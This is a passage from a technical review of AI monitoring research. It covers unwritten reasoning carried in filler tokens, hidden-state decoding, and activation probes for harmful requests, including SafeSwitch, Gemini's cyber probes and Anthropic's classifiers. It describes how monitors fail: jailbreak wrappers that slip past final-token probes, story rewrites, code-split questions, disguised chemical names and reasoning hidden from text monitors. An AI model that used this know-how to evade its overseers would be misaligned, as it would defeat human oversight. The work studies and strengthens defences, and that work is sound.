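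With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about rank 96 to rank 11 in the model's list of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of the 500 pairs. On the equations, the corresponding answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The model gave it in 6.4% of cases, and the transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7%.

The filler text was the same for both questions, so only information about the question could have caused these shifts. If the dots were only attention sinks, the transplant should have had little effect. This is stronger evidence than the patching in Qwen3-235B, where the two runs used different filler words. But it doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from this information, and complete replacements were rare. The answer position could still attend directly to the original question in the cache, so a transplant may leave the model with two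 conflicting sources.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the positions where a number is readable are the ones that matter. They paired problems that add two atomic numbers and differ only in the first element, then transplanted different parts of the filler.

| Filler positions transplanted | Ranks gained by the other answer | Model gives the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| all 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
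| 12 where the first number is most readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| the remaining 41 | 12 | 0.0% |

Twelve positions thus produced 93% of the gain in rank for the first number, and 16 positions produced 85% for the second. DeepSeek V3 therefore used each number largely from the positions where the logit lens could read it. Many of the probes on refusals and rhymes lack such evidence that the model uses the information they read. The useful information for each number still occupied a dozen or more positions, so a monitor would have to read much of the filler to be sure of finding it.

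### Decoding without labels

In these experiments, the researchers knew which numbers to look for. An auditor usually would not, so Brauer and colleagues built a decoding method that needs no labelled examples and no training. For each possible token t, it computes

score(t) = Σ [p(t) − p̄(t)], over all filler positions and the second half of the layers

where p(t) is the probability that the logit lens gives the token at one position and layer, and p̄(t) is the average of that probability over many questions. Subtracting the average removes tokens that score highly whatever the question. The method passes the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, the judge, which has to guess the intermediate values without seeing the question or the answer.

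One such list contained the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5" and "Np", the symbol for neptunium. A judge can infer that the model was working with neptunium (element 93) and boron (element 5). The list also contained the fragment "Californ", perhaps because 93 and 5 add up to 98, the atomic number of californium.

The next table shows how often the method recovered the intermediate values on questions the model answered correctly. For sums of two facts, it had to recover both numbers.

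| Task and model | Among the top two tokens | Among the judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The figures in the last column are for the better of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and range from 82% to 94%. To test whether Sonnet could do well just by guessing likely answers, Brauer and colleagues gave it lists from the wrong questions. On DeepSeek V3's retrieval tasks, its top two guesses were then right in about 1% of cases or fewer. For sums of two facts, keeping only the numbers in the lists lowered Sonnet's accuracy on DeepSeek V3 from 82.3% to 36.4%, and replacing the two correct numbers with random ones lowered it to 39.2%.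 Sonnet therefore needed both the numbers and the names. On the equations, which use meaningless variable names, Sonnet added almost nothing.

The method needs no labels, but it benefits from knowledge that an auditor may lack. For the sums, the judge's instructions said that the model had been doing a calculation and asked for exactly two numbers. Computing the average p̄ requires many similar questions, but the method still worked without it. With ten dots, omitting this step lowered Sonnet's accuracy on DeepSeek V3's sums from 82.4% to 73.8%.

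The choice of tasks helps even more, because each task splits into known steps whose results can be expressed in one or two words or numbers. The logit lens is good at finding such results because it translates hidden states into vocabulary. An intention to mislead someone may have no corresponding token, so a judge would have to infer it from related words, if any appeared. Brauer and colleagues limit their claim to tasks of this kind and to models that aren't trying to avoid detection. They leave open whether their method would work on a model trained to disguise its hidden states.

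### Held, unseen and deliberately hidden information

These experiments bear on three separate claims: that filler positions hold information about a task, that a monitor reading the text can't detect this information, and that a model deliberately hides its reasoning at those positions.

There is good evidence that filler positions can hold task information. Brauer and colleagues decoded it from both of their main models and showed with transplant experiments that DeepSeek V3 uses it. The evidence from Qwen3-235B is weaker, because its accuracy sometimes improved even when the filler tokens couldn't attend to the question. For closed models such as Opus 4.5, outsiders can measure the gain in accuracy but can't inspect the hidden states.

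In these experiments, the same dots accompany every question, so a text monitor can't tell from them whether the model is adding 77 and 35 or two other numbers. A monitor could still flag a long run of meaningless tokens in a model's output, but ordinary-looking text that served the same purpose would be harder to notice. Baherwani and colleagues did not test natural reasoning text as filler.

None of these experiments shows a model choosing to hide its reasoning. In most of them, the researchers inserted the filler. Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler it wrote itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when it counted to 25, but it had been shown examples and told not to reason in words. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler could help Claude Opus 4.5 follow a simple extra rule that its visible output didn't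 mention, without reducing its accuracy on its main task. The researchers gave the model this rule, so the result shows that it can do this but not that it has a motive to.

Baherwani and colleagues also looked for hidden reasoning under pressure from a monitor. They gave Qwen3-235B two maths questions at once and rewarded it for answering the second correctly while keeping reasoning about it out of its work on the first. A model that needed more tokens to work out the second answer could have learned to do so while appearing to discuss the first question. Instead, Qwen3-235B wrote empty text where its work on the first question should have been, and still answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Replacing that text with a single random token made no difference, so the model wasn't using its content. The questions may have been too easy to require hidden preparation.

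### Unwritten reasoning in newer models

Several of the tasks in these studies are too easy for stronger models. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems without filler, so adding filler could barely improve its score. Newer studies therefore measure how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published such measurements for recent models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models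 AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models took.

Greenblatt used a similar scale and found that repeating the problem let models solve problems about 1.3 times as long, and that filler helped at most as much. The increase from 6 to 40 minutes is almost sevenfold. The two scales may not match exactly, but the difference is large enough to suggest that improvements in the models now add far more unwritten reasoning than filler does.

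In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. It may therefore grow as a by-product of making models more capable. Baherwani and colleagues point out that developers also have a commercial reason to encourage it, because shorter outputs cost less to produce.

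AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual safeguard as a second AI system that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. If the agent can solve a problem without writing anything down, the second system can review only its actions. A monitor that reads hidden states could still find intermediate results, but without filler there is no separate stretch of tokens to search. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers without filler, the two numbers were only weakly readable at the answer position, while the sum was much clearer. A monitor that reads only that position can therefore find the result but miss much of how the model reached it.

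## Tests of monitors that read only the final prompt token

In the filler experiments, intermediate results stayed spread over a dozen or more positions. But many monitors for harmful requests read only the final prompt token, because attention can bring information there from the whole prompt. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for using the final token's hidden state to represent a prompt.

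Reading one position also takes little compute and storage. The monitor processes a single vector however long the prompt is, and it produces a result before the model writes anything. The monitor in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) stores 4,096 numbers per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B. Storing one layer's hidden states at every position of a 1,000-token prompt would take about four million numbers.

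Mohammad and Bayazıt found that the last token worked best for their harm direction. In Llama-3.1-8B it gave an F1 score of 86.3, compared with 84.1 for the average over all tokens and 80.6 for the first token. The causal mask prevents the first token from holding information about later tokens, so that token's high score suggests the test was easy. If two thirds of the prompts were harmful, for example, a monitor that flagged every prompt would score 80. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered the last token's score to 81.5.

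### SafeSwitch

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, built a safeguard that depends on this position. They reasoned that a harmful answer requires both a harmful request and a model that complies, and trained a probe for each:

p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

SafeSwitch's request probe reads the final prompt token, while its compliance probe reads the hidden state after the model has written three tokens of its answer. Waiting for those three tokens improved the compliance probe's predictions but would have made the request probe's worse. If the product of the two probes' outputs exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch replaces the model's last matrix, which turns hidden states into word scores, with one trained to write refusals that include an explanation.

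A low score from the request probe prevents the replacement, because the product can't exceed p(harmful request). If the probe gives a harmful prompt 0.4, the product is at most 0.4 even when the model is certain to comply, and the replacement never happens.

Both probes are small networks with a middle layer of 64 units. Han and colleagues trained them on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories of harm, and harmless versions of them written by GPT-4o. To keep the probes from relying on style or sentence structure, they had GPT-4o give each harmless version the same sentence structure as the original. For example, it turned a request for cleaning products that could poison a neighbour's dog into one for desserts to serve at a friend's party.

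SafeSwitch reduced the share of SORRY-Bench requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with from 58% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered from 73.5% to 62.5%. Because the probes were trained on SORRY-Bench requests, the drop in compliance is weak evidence of how well SafeSwitch handles unfamiliar kinds of attack. Han and colleagues suspected that some of the errors arose because the final token lacks context from earlier ones. For example, the probes missed a harmful prompt that contained a request for an insult after two harmless tasks, one of which was to explain quantum computers.

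### The same requests in jailbreak wrappers

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested whether such a probe still detects a harmful request inside a jailbreak wrapper, text such as a role-play scenario or extra instructions placed around the request. Doda used Han and colleagues' published probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained similar probes for Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct, without any wrapped prompts. The test used SORRY-Bench requests that the probes hadn't seen, first plain and then in wrappers from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, for a total of 900 wrapped prompts per model.

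| Model | Plain requests detected | Wrapped requests detected | Wrapped requests missed | XSTest false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 250 | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 118 | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 328 | 36.0% |

The probes detected at least 96% of plain requests from HarmBench and 99% of those from AdvBench, so unfamiliar requests don't explain the drop. Other probes have failed on new datasets even without wrappers. Wang and colleagues trained probes on ordinary harmful and harmless datasets. Accuracy exceeded 98% there, but the probes detected at most 43% of AdvBench requests and sometimes almost none. They also flagged most prompts in which a harmless word had replaced the harmful one, as in "How to make a bread". SafeSwitch's matched training pairs may have prevented this problem, but they did not prevent the drop on wrapped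 requests.

Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but it would also flag more harmless prompts. For Llama, Doda reports a mean final-token score of 0.174 for a subset of the missed prompts, below the XSTest mean of 0.229. False positives are already common with such probes. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) averaged the hidden states of the last eight tokens, and the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

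Doda doesn't report how the models answered the wrapped requests. A model may refuse a request that the probe misses, so the miss rates are not rates of harmful answers. The answers could also help explain the misses, because Zhao and colleagues found that the final prompt token largely reflects whether the model will refuse. The probe may therefore miss a wrapped request because the wrapper has already made the model likely to comply. If so, the monitor would fail when it is needed most, on harmful requests that the model is likely to answer.

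### Wider probes

The probe's first layer reduces the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state to 64 weighted sums. A change to the hidden state that leaves all 64 sums the same can't affect the score. More sums might capture what the probe misses, so Doda trained wider versions on the same data. The table shows the share of wrapped requests they detected.

| Weighted sums | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
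|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| 128 | 74.3% | 83.1% | 58.2% |
| 256 | 75.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| 512 | 76.3% | 91.9% | 56.2% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 87.6% | 55.7% |

Widening the probe to compute sixteen times as many sums helped slightly on Llama, made no consistent difference on Mistral and hurt performance on OLMo3. The training data probably explains this. Training on plain prompts favors sums that separate plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones, and it doesn't train a wider probe to detect anything else.

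### The direction of the missed prompts

Doda then examined how the missed prompts differ from ordinary harmless ones at the final prompt token. Let d be the average hidden state of the missed prompts minus that of the harmless training prompts. The part of d that can affect the probe is its projection Πd onto the space spanned by the 64 sums. Its share of the squared length is

E = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

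For example, if a probe responds only to the first of two numbers and d = (0.6, 0.8), then E = 0.36. The table compares d with the direction from harmless to harmful training prompts.

| Model | E, plain harmful prompts | E, missed wrapped prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.3% | 2.4% |
| OLMo3-7B | 12.6% | 3.2% |

Over 96% of the squared length of the missed prompts' direction thus lies outside the space the probe responds to. Within that space, Doda also found that the difference between the averages of the caught and missed wrapped prompts was similar to the direction of plain harmful requests, with cosine similarities of 0.68 to 0.78. Doda concludes that the probe catches a wrapped request when the request's hidden state still resembles that of a plain harmful one, and misses it when the wrapper has moved the state away.

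The percentages make the effect look larger than it is. A random direction would have an E of about 64/4,096, or 1.6%, and the probes detect 95% of plain harmful requests with an E of only 9% to 13%. The comparison is also partly circular. Prompts count as missed when the probe fails to flag them, so their average is bound to differ little from that of harmless prompts in ways the probe can detect.

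The direction of the missed prompts also includes every other difference between wrapped and ordinary prompts, such as length, role play and unusual instructions. Much of what the probe doesn't respond to may therefore be information about the wrapper rather than a hidden sign of harm. Testing harmless requests in the same wrappers would separate the two, but Doda did not do this.

### High scores before the final token

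Doda applied the same probe to the hidden state at every prompt position to find out whether the missed requests were detectable earlier in the prompt. This test requires knowing where the harmful request is, so Doda searched for its exact sequence of tokens.

| Model | Missed prompts | Request located | Mean of highest scores within the request | Mean score at the final prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
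| Llama-3.1-8B | 250 | 87 | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 | 65 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| OLMo3-7B | 328 | 127 | 0.946 | 0.121 |

In every prompt where Doda could locate the request, the probe's score exceeded 0.5 somewhere within that request. For plain harmful requests, the score also stayed high at the final prompt token, averaging at least 0.889. Doda therefore describes the failure as positional, since evidence of harm appears at the request but is no longer detectable at the end of the prompt.

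Across the three models, the search found the request in 279 of the 696 missed prompts (40%). The search required an exact match, so it could not find requests that a wrapper had reworded or disguised. The other 417 prompts may therefore include those where the harm is hardest to detect at any position.

The probe also gives harmless prompts high scores, which is a more serious problem. When Doda used the highest score at any position, the probe flagged 100% of both the wrapped requests and the harmless XSTest prompts. In Llama, the highest score in each XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as in the harmful requests. A high score at an earlier position is therefore not evidence of harm by itself.

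The likely reason is that the probe learned only from hidden states at the final prompt token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that hidden states at earlier tokens have a different average and spread. Suppose a probe flags scores above 0, and at the final prompt token harmless prompts average −2 and harmful ones +2. If the hidden states at an earlier token are shifted in a way that adds 5 to every score, the averages there become +3 and +7, both above the threshold.

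| Position | Harmless average | Harmful average | Threshold that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| final prompt token | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| earlier word | +3 | +7 | +5 |

With the old threshold of 0, the probe flags both kinds of prompt at the earlier word, although the gap between their scores is as large as before. False positives on every XSTest prompt therefore show only that this probe, with this threshold, can't establish whether the request positions hold usable evidence of harm. In tests on truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* likewise reports losses when every token was scored with a direction fitted at the last one. It attributes them to this mismatch and leaves open whether a direction fitted on all tokens would work.

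Taking the maximum makes the mismatch worse, because a single high-scoring position is enough to flag a prompt. The first token usually has the same hidden state in every prompt, since nothing comes before it. If its score exceeded 0.5, the probe would flag every prompt. Doda doesn't report which positions scored highest in the XSTest prompts, so the highest scores may not be on the user's words. A fairer test would compare harmful and harmless requests at the same position in the same wrapper.

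### A model of the whole trajectory

Doda's trajectory model avoids this mismatch because it is trained on the same token positions it reads. It treats the hidden states over the user's text as a sequence and classifies that sequence by whether it more closely resembles one from a harmful prompt or a harmless one. Like the probes, it was trained only on plain prompts.

Doda first reduced each hidden state to 64 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. PCA doesn't use the harmful and harmless labels, so it can keep differences that a probe trained on those labels would discard. In the PCA space, the direction of the missed prompts had an E of 11.5% for Llama, 29.2% for Mistral and 33.7% for OLMo3, although this space has the same number of dimensions as the probe's.

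The next step was to fit two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. Each assumes that the text moves between two unobserved regimes. At every token, the current regime produces a vector from its own bell-shaped distribution, and the text then stays in that regime or switches to the other with a fixed probability. For a sequence of shortened vectors z₁, …, z_T, the model's probability density is

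p(z₁, …, z_T) = Σ π(r₁) · g(z₁ | r₁) · Π A(rₜ₋₁, rₜ) · g(zₜ | rₜ)

The sum is over every possible sequence of regimes r₁, …, r_T, and the product is over tokens 2 to T. π is the probability of starting in a regime, A is the probability of moving from one regime to another, and g is the density of a vector in a given regime.

The score compares the two models and divides by the number of tokens:

s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

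If a 50-token text has log densities of −4,000 under the harmful model and −4,020 under the harmless one, then s = 20/50 = 0.4. Doda chose the threshold that best separated the plain training prompts and did not adjust it on wrapped requests or XSTest.

| Model | Missed requests recovered | All wrapped requests detected | XSTest false positives, final-token probe | XSTest false positives, trajectory model |
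|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 236 of 250 | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 106 of 118 | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 310 of 328 | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model did better than the final-token probe on both wrapped requests and XSTest, so its extra detections didn't come just from flagging more prompts. Of the prompts the probe caught, it missed only 3 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 9 in OLMo3. Hidden states over the user's text therefore contain information that separates these wrapped requests from XSTest prompts, and a model trained only on plain prompts can use it.

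That information may not be about harm. All the wrapped prompts contained harmful requests, while the harmless prompts were plain, so a detector that recognized wrappers would also have scored well. The likelihood ratio could also make any unfamiliar text look harmful if the harmful model has a broader distribution, which gives more weight to outliers. Suppose each token has just one number, and both models have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 2 in the harmful model and 1 in the harmless one. A value of 5 is unusual for both, but its log density is 8.7 higher under the harmful model. Doda doesn't report how broad the fitted distributions were.

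Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, show that a request's framing, or how it is presented, can reveal many jailbreaks on its own. They trained a small network to separate a prompt's goal from its framing, then built a detector that uses only the framing. The detector improved on existing ones in several model families. Their training prompts vary goal and framing independently and include harmless goals, the kind of control that Doda's test lacks.

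Length is another possible explanation, since a wrapper makes a prompt longer. Doda measured the rank correlations between length and score within each set of prompts. They were between −0.03 and 0.29 for wrapped requests and between 0.30 and 0.48 for XSTest, so length doesn't fully determine the score within a set. The difference in length between the sets could still affect the scores. The positive correlations on XSTest suggest that long harmless prompts might cause more false positives than XSTest's short questions do.

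It is also unclear whether token order matters. Unlike the final-token probe, the trajectory model takes order into account, but it also reads many positions and learns from them. Simpler pooling rules trained on the same positions might recover as many requests. Doda presents the model as a diagnostic tool, not as a monitor ready for use.

### Requirements for a causal test

Doda leaves to future work the causal interventions needed to show that the wrapper prevents evidence of harm at the request from reaching the final prompt token. A suitable experiment would pair harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length, in the same wrapper. Researchers would copy the hidden states at the harmful request into the harmless prompt, then measure the final-token score and the model's answer.

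If the model began to refuse but the score stayed low, the request positions would hold information that affects the answer without reaching the final prompt token in a form the probe detects. If neither the response nor the score changed, the information the probe detects at the request might not affect the model's behaviour. Repeating the swap without the wrapper would show how much of the effect the wrapper blocks. Wrapper text before the request can change the request's hidden states, while text after it can only affect later positions, so researchers would need to test the two separately.

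The choice of layer also matters. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used a similar design to study how chat training changes a model's judgment of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. He swapped hidden states between versions of a model from different training stages, at the text, at the question after it or at the last position. From the middle layers on, swapping the states after the text transferred the change in judgment, but swapping those at the text did not. If information about harm moves the same way, swapping the request's hidden states only in later layers would have no effect, even if the model had relied on them in earlier layers.

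## Monitors that combine many positions, in tests and in deployment

A monitor that reads every position can detect a harmful request even if no clear sign of it reaches the final prompt token, but it has to combine thousands of scores into one decision. How it pools these scores affects whether it finds a short harmful passage in a long text and how often it flags harmless text.

### Pooling rules

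Suppose a linear probe gives each position t in a text of T tokens the score s(t) = w·h(t) + b. The sums and maxima in the table run over all positions, and MultiMax also sums the results of several heads.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| mean | (1/T) · Σ s(t) |
| maximum | max s(t) |
| exponential moving average | max E(t), where E(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·E(t−1) and E(0) = 0 |
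| attention-weighted mean | Σ a(t)·(v·h(t)), where a(t) is proportional to exp(q·h(t)) and the weights sum to 1 |
| MultiMax | Σ over heads k of max (v_k·h(t)) |
| maximum of rolling means | max (1/n)·[s(t) + s(t−1) + … + s(t−n+1)] |

The exponential moving average gives the newest token a weight of α and gradually reduces the weight of older tokens. The attention-weighted mean uses two learned vectors, q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines its score. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, has several scoring vectors and uses only the highest-scoring token for each. The maximum of rolling means averages every run of n neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

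In this example, a 10,000-token prompt contains ten adjacent tokens that describe an attack and score +5, while all the others score −1. The monitor flags anything above 0. For comparison, the last column shows a harmless prompt of the same length with a single token at +5, perhaps an alarming technical term.

| Pooling rule | Ten adjacent tokens at +5 | One harmless token at +5 |
|---|---|---|
| mean | −0.994 | −0.9994 |
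| maximum | +5 | +5 |
| exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | +4.99 | +2 |
| maximum of ten-token means | +5 | −0.4 |

The mean misses the attack, and the maximum flags both prompts. Only the ten-token window separates the two prompts at this threshold, because the harmless token's nine neighbours pull the window's average down to (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4. The moving average also flags the harmless prompt, because at α = 0.5 a single token gets half the weight.

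The attention-weighted mean depends on the weights the probe has learned. If each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the score is +2.0 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but −0.45 in one of 10,000. In the longer prompt, the combined weight of the ordinary tokens exceeds that of the ten harmful ones. A probe can therefore work well on the short texts it was trained on and fail on longer ones.

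### Evidence in one place or spread over the text

No pooling rule is best for every property. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes were trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations from synthetic conversations and tested on six other datasets. The mean, the attention-weighted mean and a similar rule that weights tokens by their own scores did best, while the last token consistently did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. On one set of medical dialogues, the maximum did nearly as well, perhaps because particular words reveal the stakes.

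Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same for high-stakes conversations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a new dataset, the best mean probe had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.687 for the best last-token probe. But for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the mean probes did worst.

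This reversal occurs because the honest and sycophantic replies in the sycophancy data follow the same template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in", and differ only in the country at the end. The mean dilutes this one word with all the words they share. A probe with learned attention remained competitive, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the model's repetition of the user's wrong answer.

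EleutherAI, an open research group, compared attention, mean and last-token probes on two small Gemma models. Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets, including jailbreak prompts, news articles and product reviews. Last-token probes generally won on a second collection, from earlier work on what individual neurons represent. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes but were not clearly better than last-token probes on the second collection. This is surprising because an attention probe could imitate a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the last position, and it shows that a probe won't necessarily learn a good rule that it can represent.

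*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on harmful responses, learned attention did consistently worse than a plain mean over the response. One explanation it offers is that an attention probe must also learn which tokens to read, and has little chance to do so when the training data contain few examples of harm.

For truthfulness, pooling can also remove useful information. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* refitted its probes on the average hidden state of each answer, rather than applying a last-token probe to other positions. AUROC for truthfulness in a Llama model still fell by 0.016 from 0.957, while AUROC for sentiment hardly changed. Whether a short answer is true may become clear only at its end, whereas sentiment appears throughout a review.

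Taking the maximum over positions has an advantage on long answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested probes for false statements in answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The maximum beat probes that read a fixed position by 7 to 22 percentage points of AUROC. In one model, its lead over the mean was 8 points for answers of up to 256 tokens and 12 points for the longer ones, although the prompts and the share of false answers also differed. A long answer may contain only a few false claims, which is the situation in the worked example.

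### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well pooling rules work on much longer texts. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests or to harmful ones. The ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

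The last column of the table is a weighted average of the error rates on all nine test sets, including short prompts and jailbreaks. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The last row gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify the prompt.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False positives, long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
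|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling means with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The mean and the attention-weighted mean missed nearly all the long attacks. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 88% of these attacks and raised no false alarms on long inputs, as one would expect from dilution. They nonetheless describe the probe as prone to false alarms on long inputs.

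MultiMax solved this problem but flagged about one in thirteen ordinary long prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them, because each additional head adds its highest score from anywhere in the prompt. The rolling version takes the highest attention-weighted mean across windows of ten tokens. It missed slightly more attacks than MultiMax, but its false-positive rate was one-sixth of MultiMax's.

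Training on long prompts also worked, and the attention probe trained this way had the lowest weighted error of any probe. But it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the hidden states for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit into the memory of Google's processors. A better pooling rule worked nearly as well without this expense. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs. It independently arrived at rules similar to MultiMax, and its best design had a weighted error of 2.5%.

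The researchers also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade. The cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining prompts to the language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars for most settings overlap, so the ranking of the best designs is uncertain.

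Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. The published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic. They also cover only prompts, so they don't show whether a probe could stop an answer that becomes harmful partway through.

Attackers remain a serious problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the rolling probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Each rewrite was a single attempt, made without feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker could probably do better. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

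### Anthropic's probe classifiers

Anthropic had encountered the problem of long inputs earlier, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which tested three kinds of probe for requests about biological weapons. The first used the mean of the activations across tokens. The second was also trained on means, but in use it scored each token and took the maximum of an exponential moving average of the scores. The third appended a question asking whether the prompt contained information enabling biological harm, and read only the last token. As with probes at an inserted assistant header, the extra text makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at one position.

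The moving average and the added question performed about equally well. Both did better than a separate classifier that used about 2% as much computation as the main model, but worse than one that used about 9%. The mean probe did worse than even the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. In the study's illustrative estimates, the added question takes 3% as much computation as the main model, while the moving average, which reads every position, takes 0.1%. The question takes more because it adds tokens for the model to process.

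These probes read only the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that get past monitors that read only the prompt or only the response. In one, the attacker splits a harmful question among several functions in a piece of code and asks the model to put it back together. The prompt looks like ordinary code, and the question may become recognizable only in the response. In another, the model replaces the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, so the response looks harmless on its own.

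Anthropic therefore replaced its separate classifiers for prompts and responses with one that reads each response together with its prompt. In tests with language-model classifiers, human attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new system's rate was about half the old one's, though 2 cases are too few for a precise comparison.

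The 2026 probe follows the same principle. It reads hidden states from all layers at every token of the prompt and response, as the model processes each one. During training, it averages its scores over the last 16 tokens. In deployment, it uses an exponential moving average instead, because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them later turns to weapons. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the shared paragraph a 50% probability of harm. Anthropic instead weights the error at each position by

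weight(t) ∝ exp(z(t)/τ)

where z(t) is the average score over the window and τ was set to 1. In a harmful conversation, a position with z = −3 then counts only about 1/400 as much as one with z = +3. The probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it recognizes the harm when it arrives. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting makes confident false alarms expensive.

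The full system is a cascade, like Google's. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation, and the final score combines the outputs of both. The table compares this cascade with the earlier systems. "Weaknesses" are attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions about weapons. The last column shows how much real traffic each system refused or would have refused.

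| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Weaknesses per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

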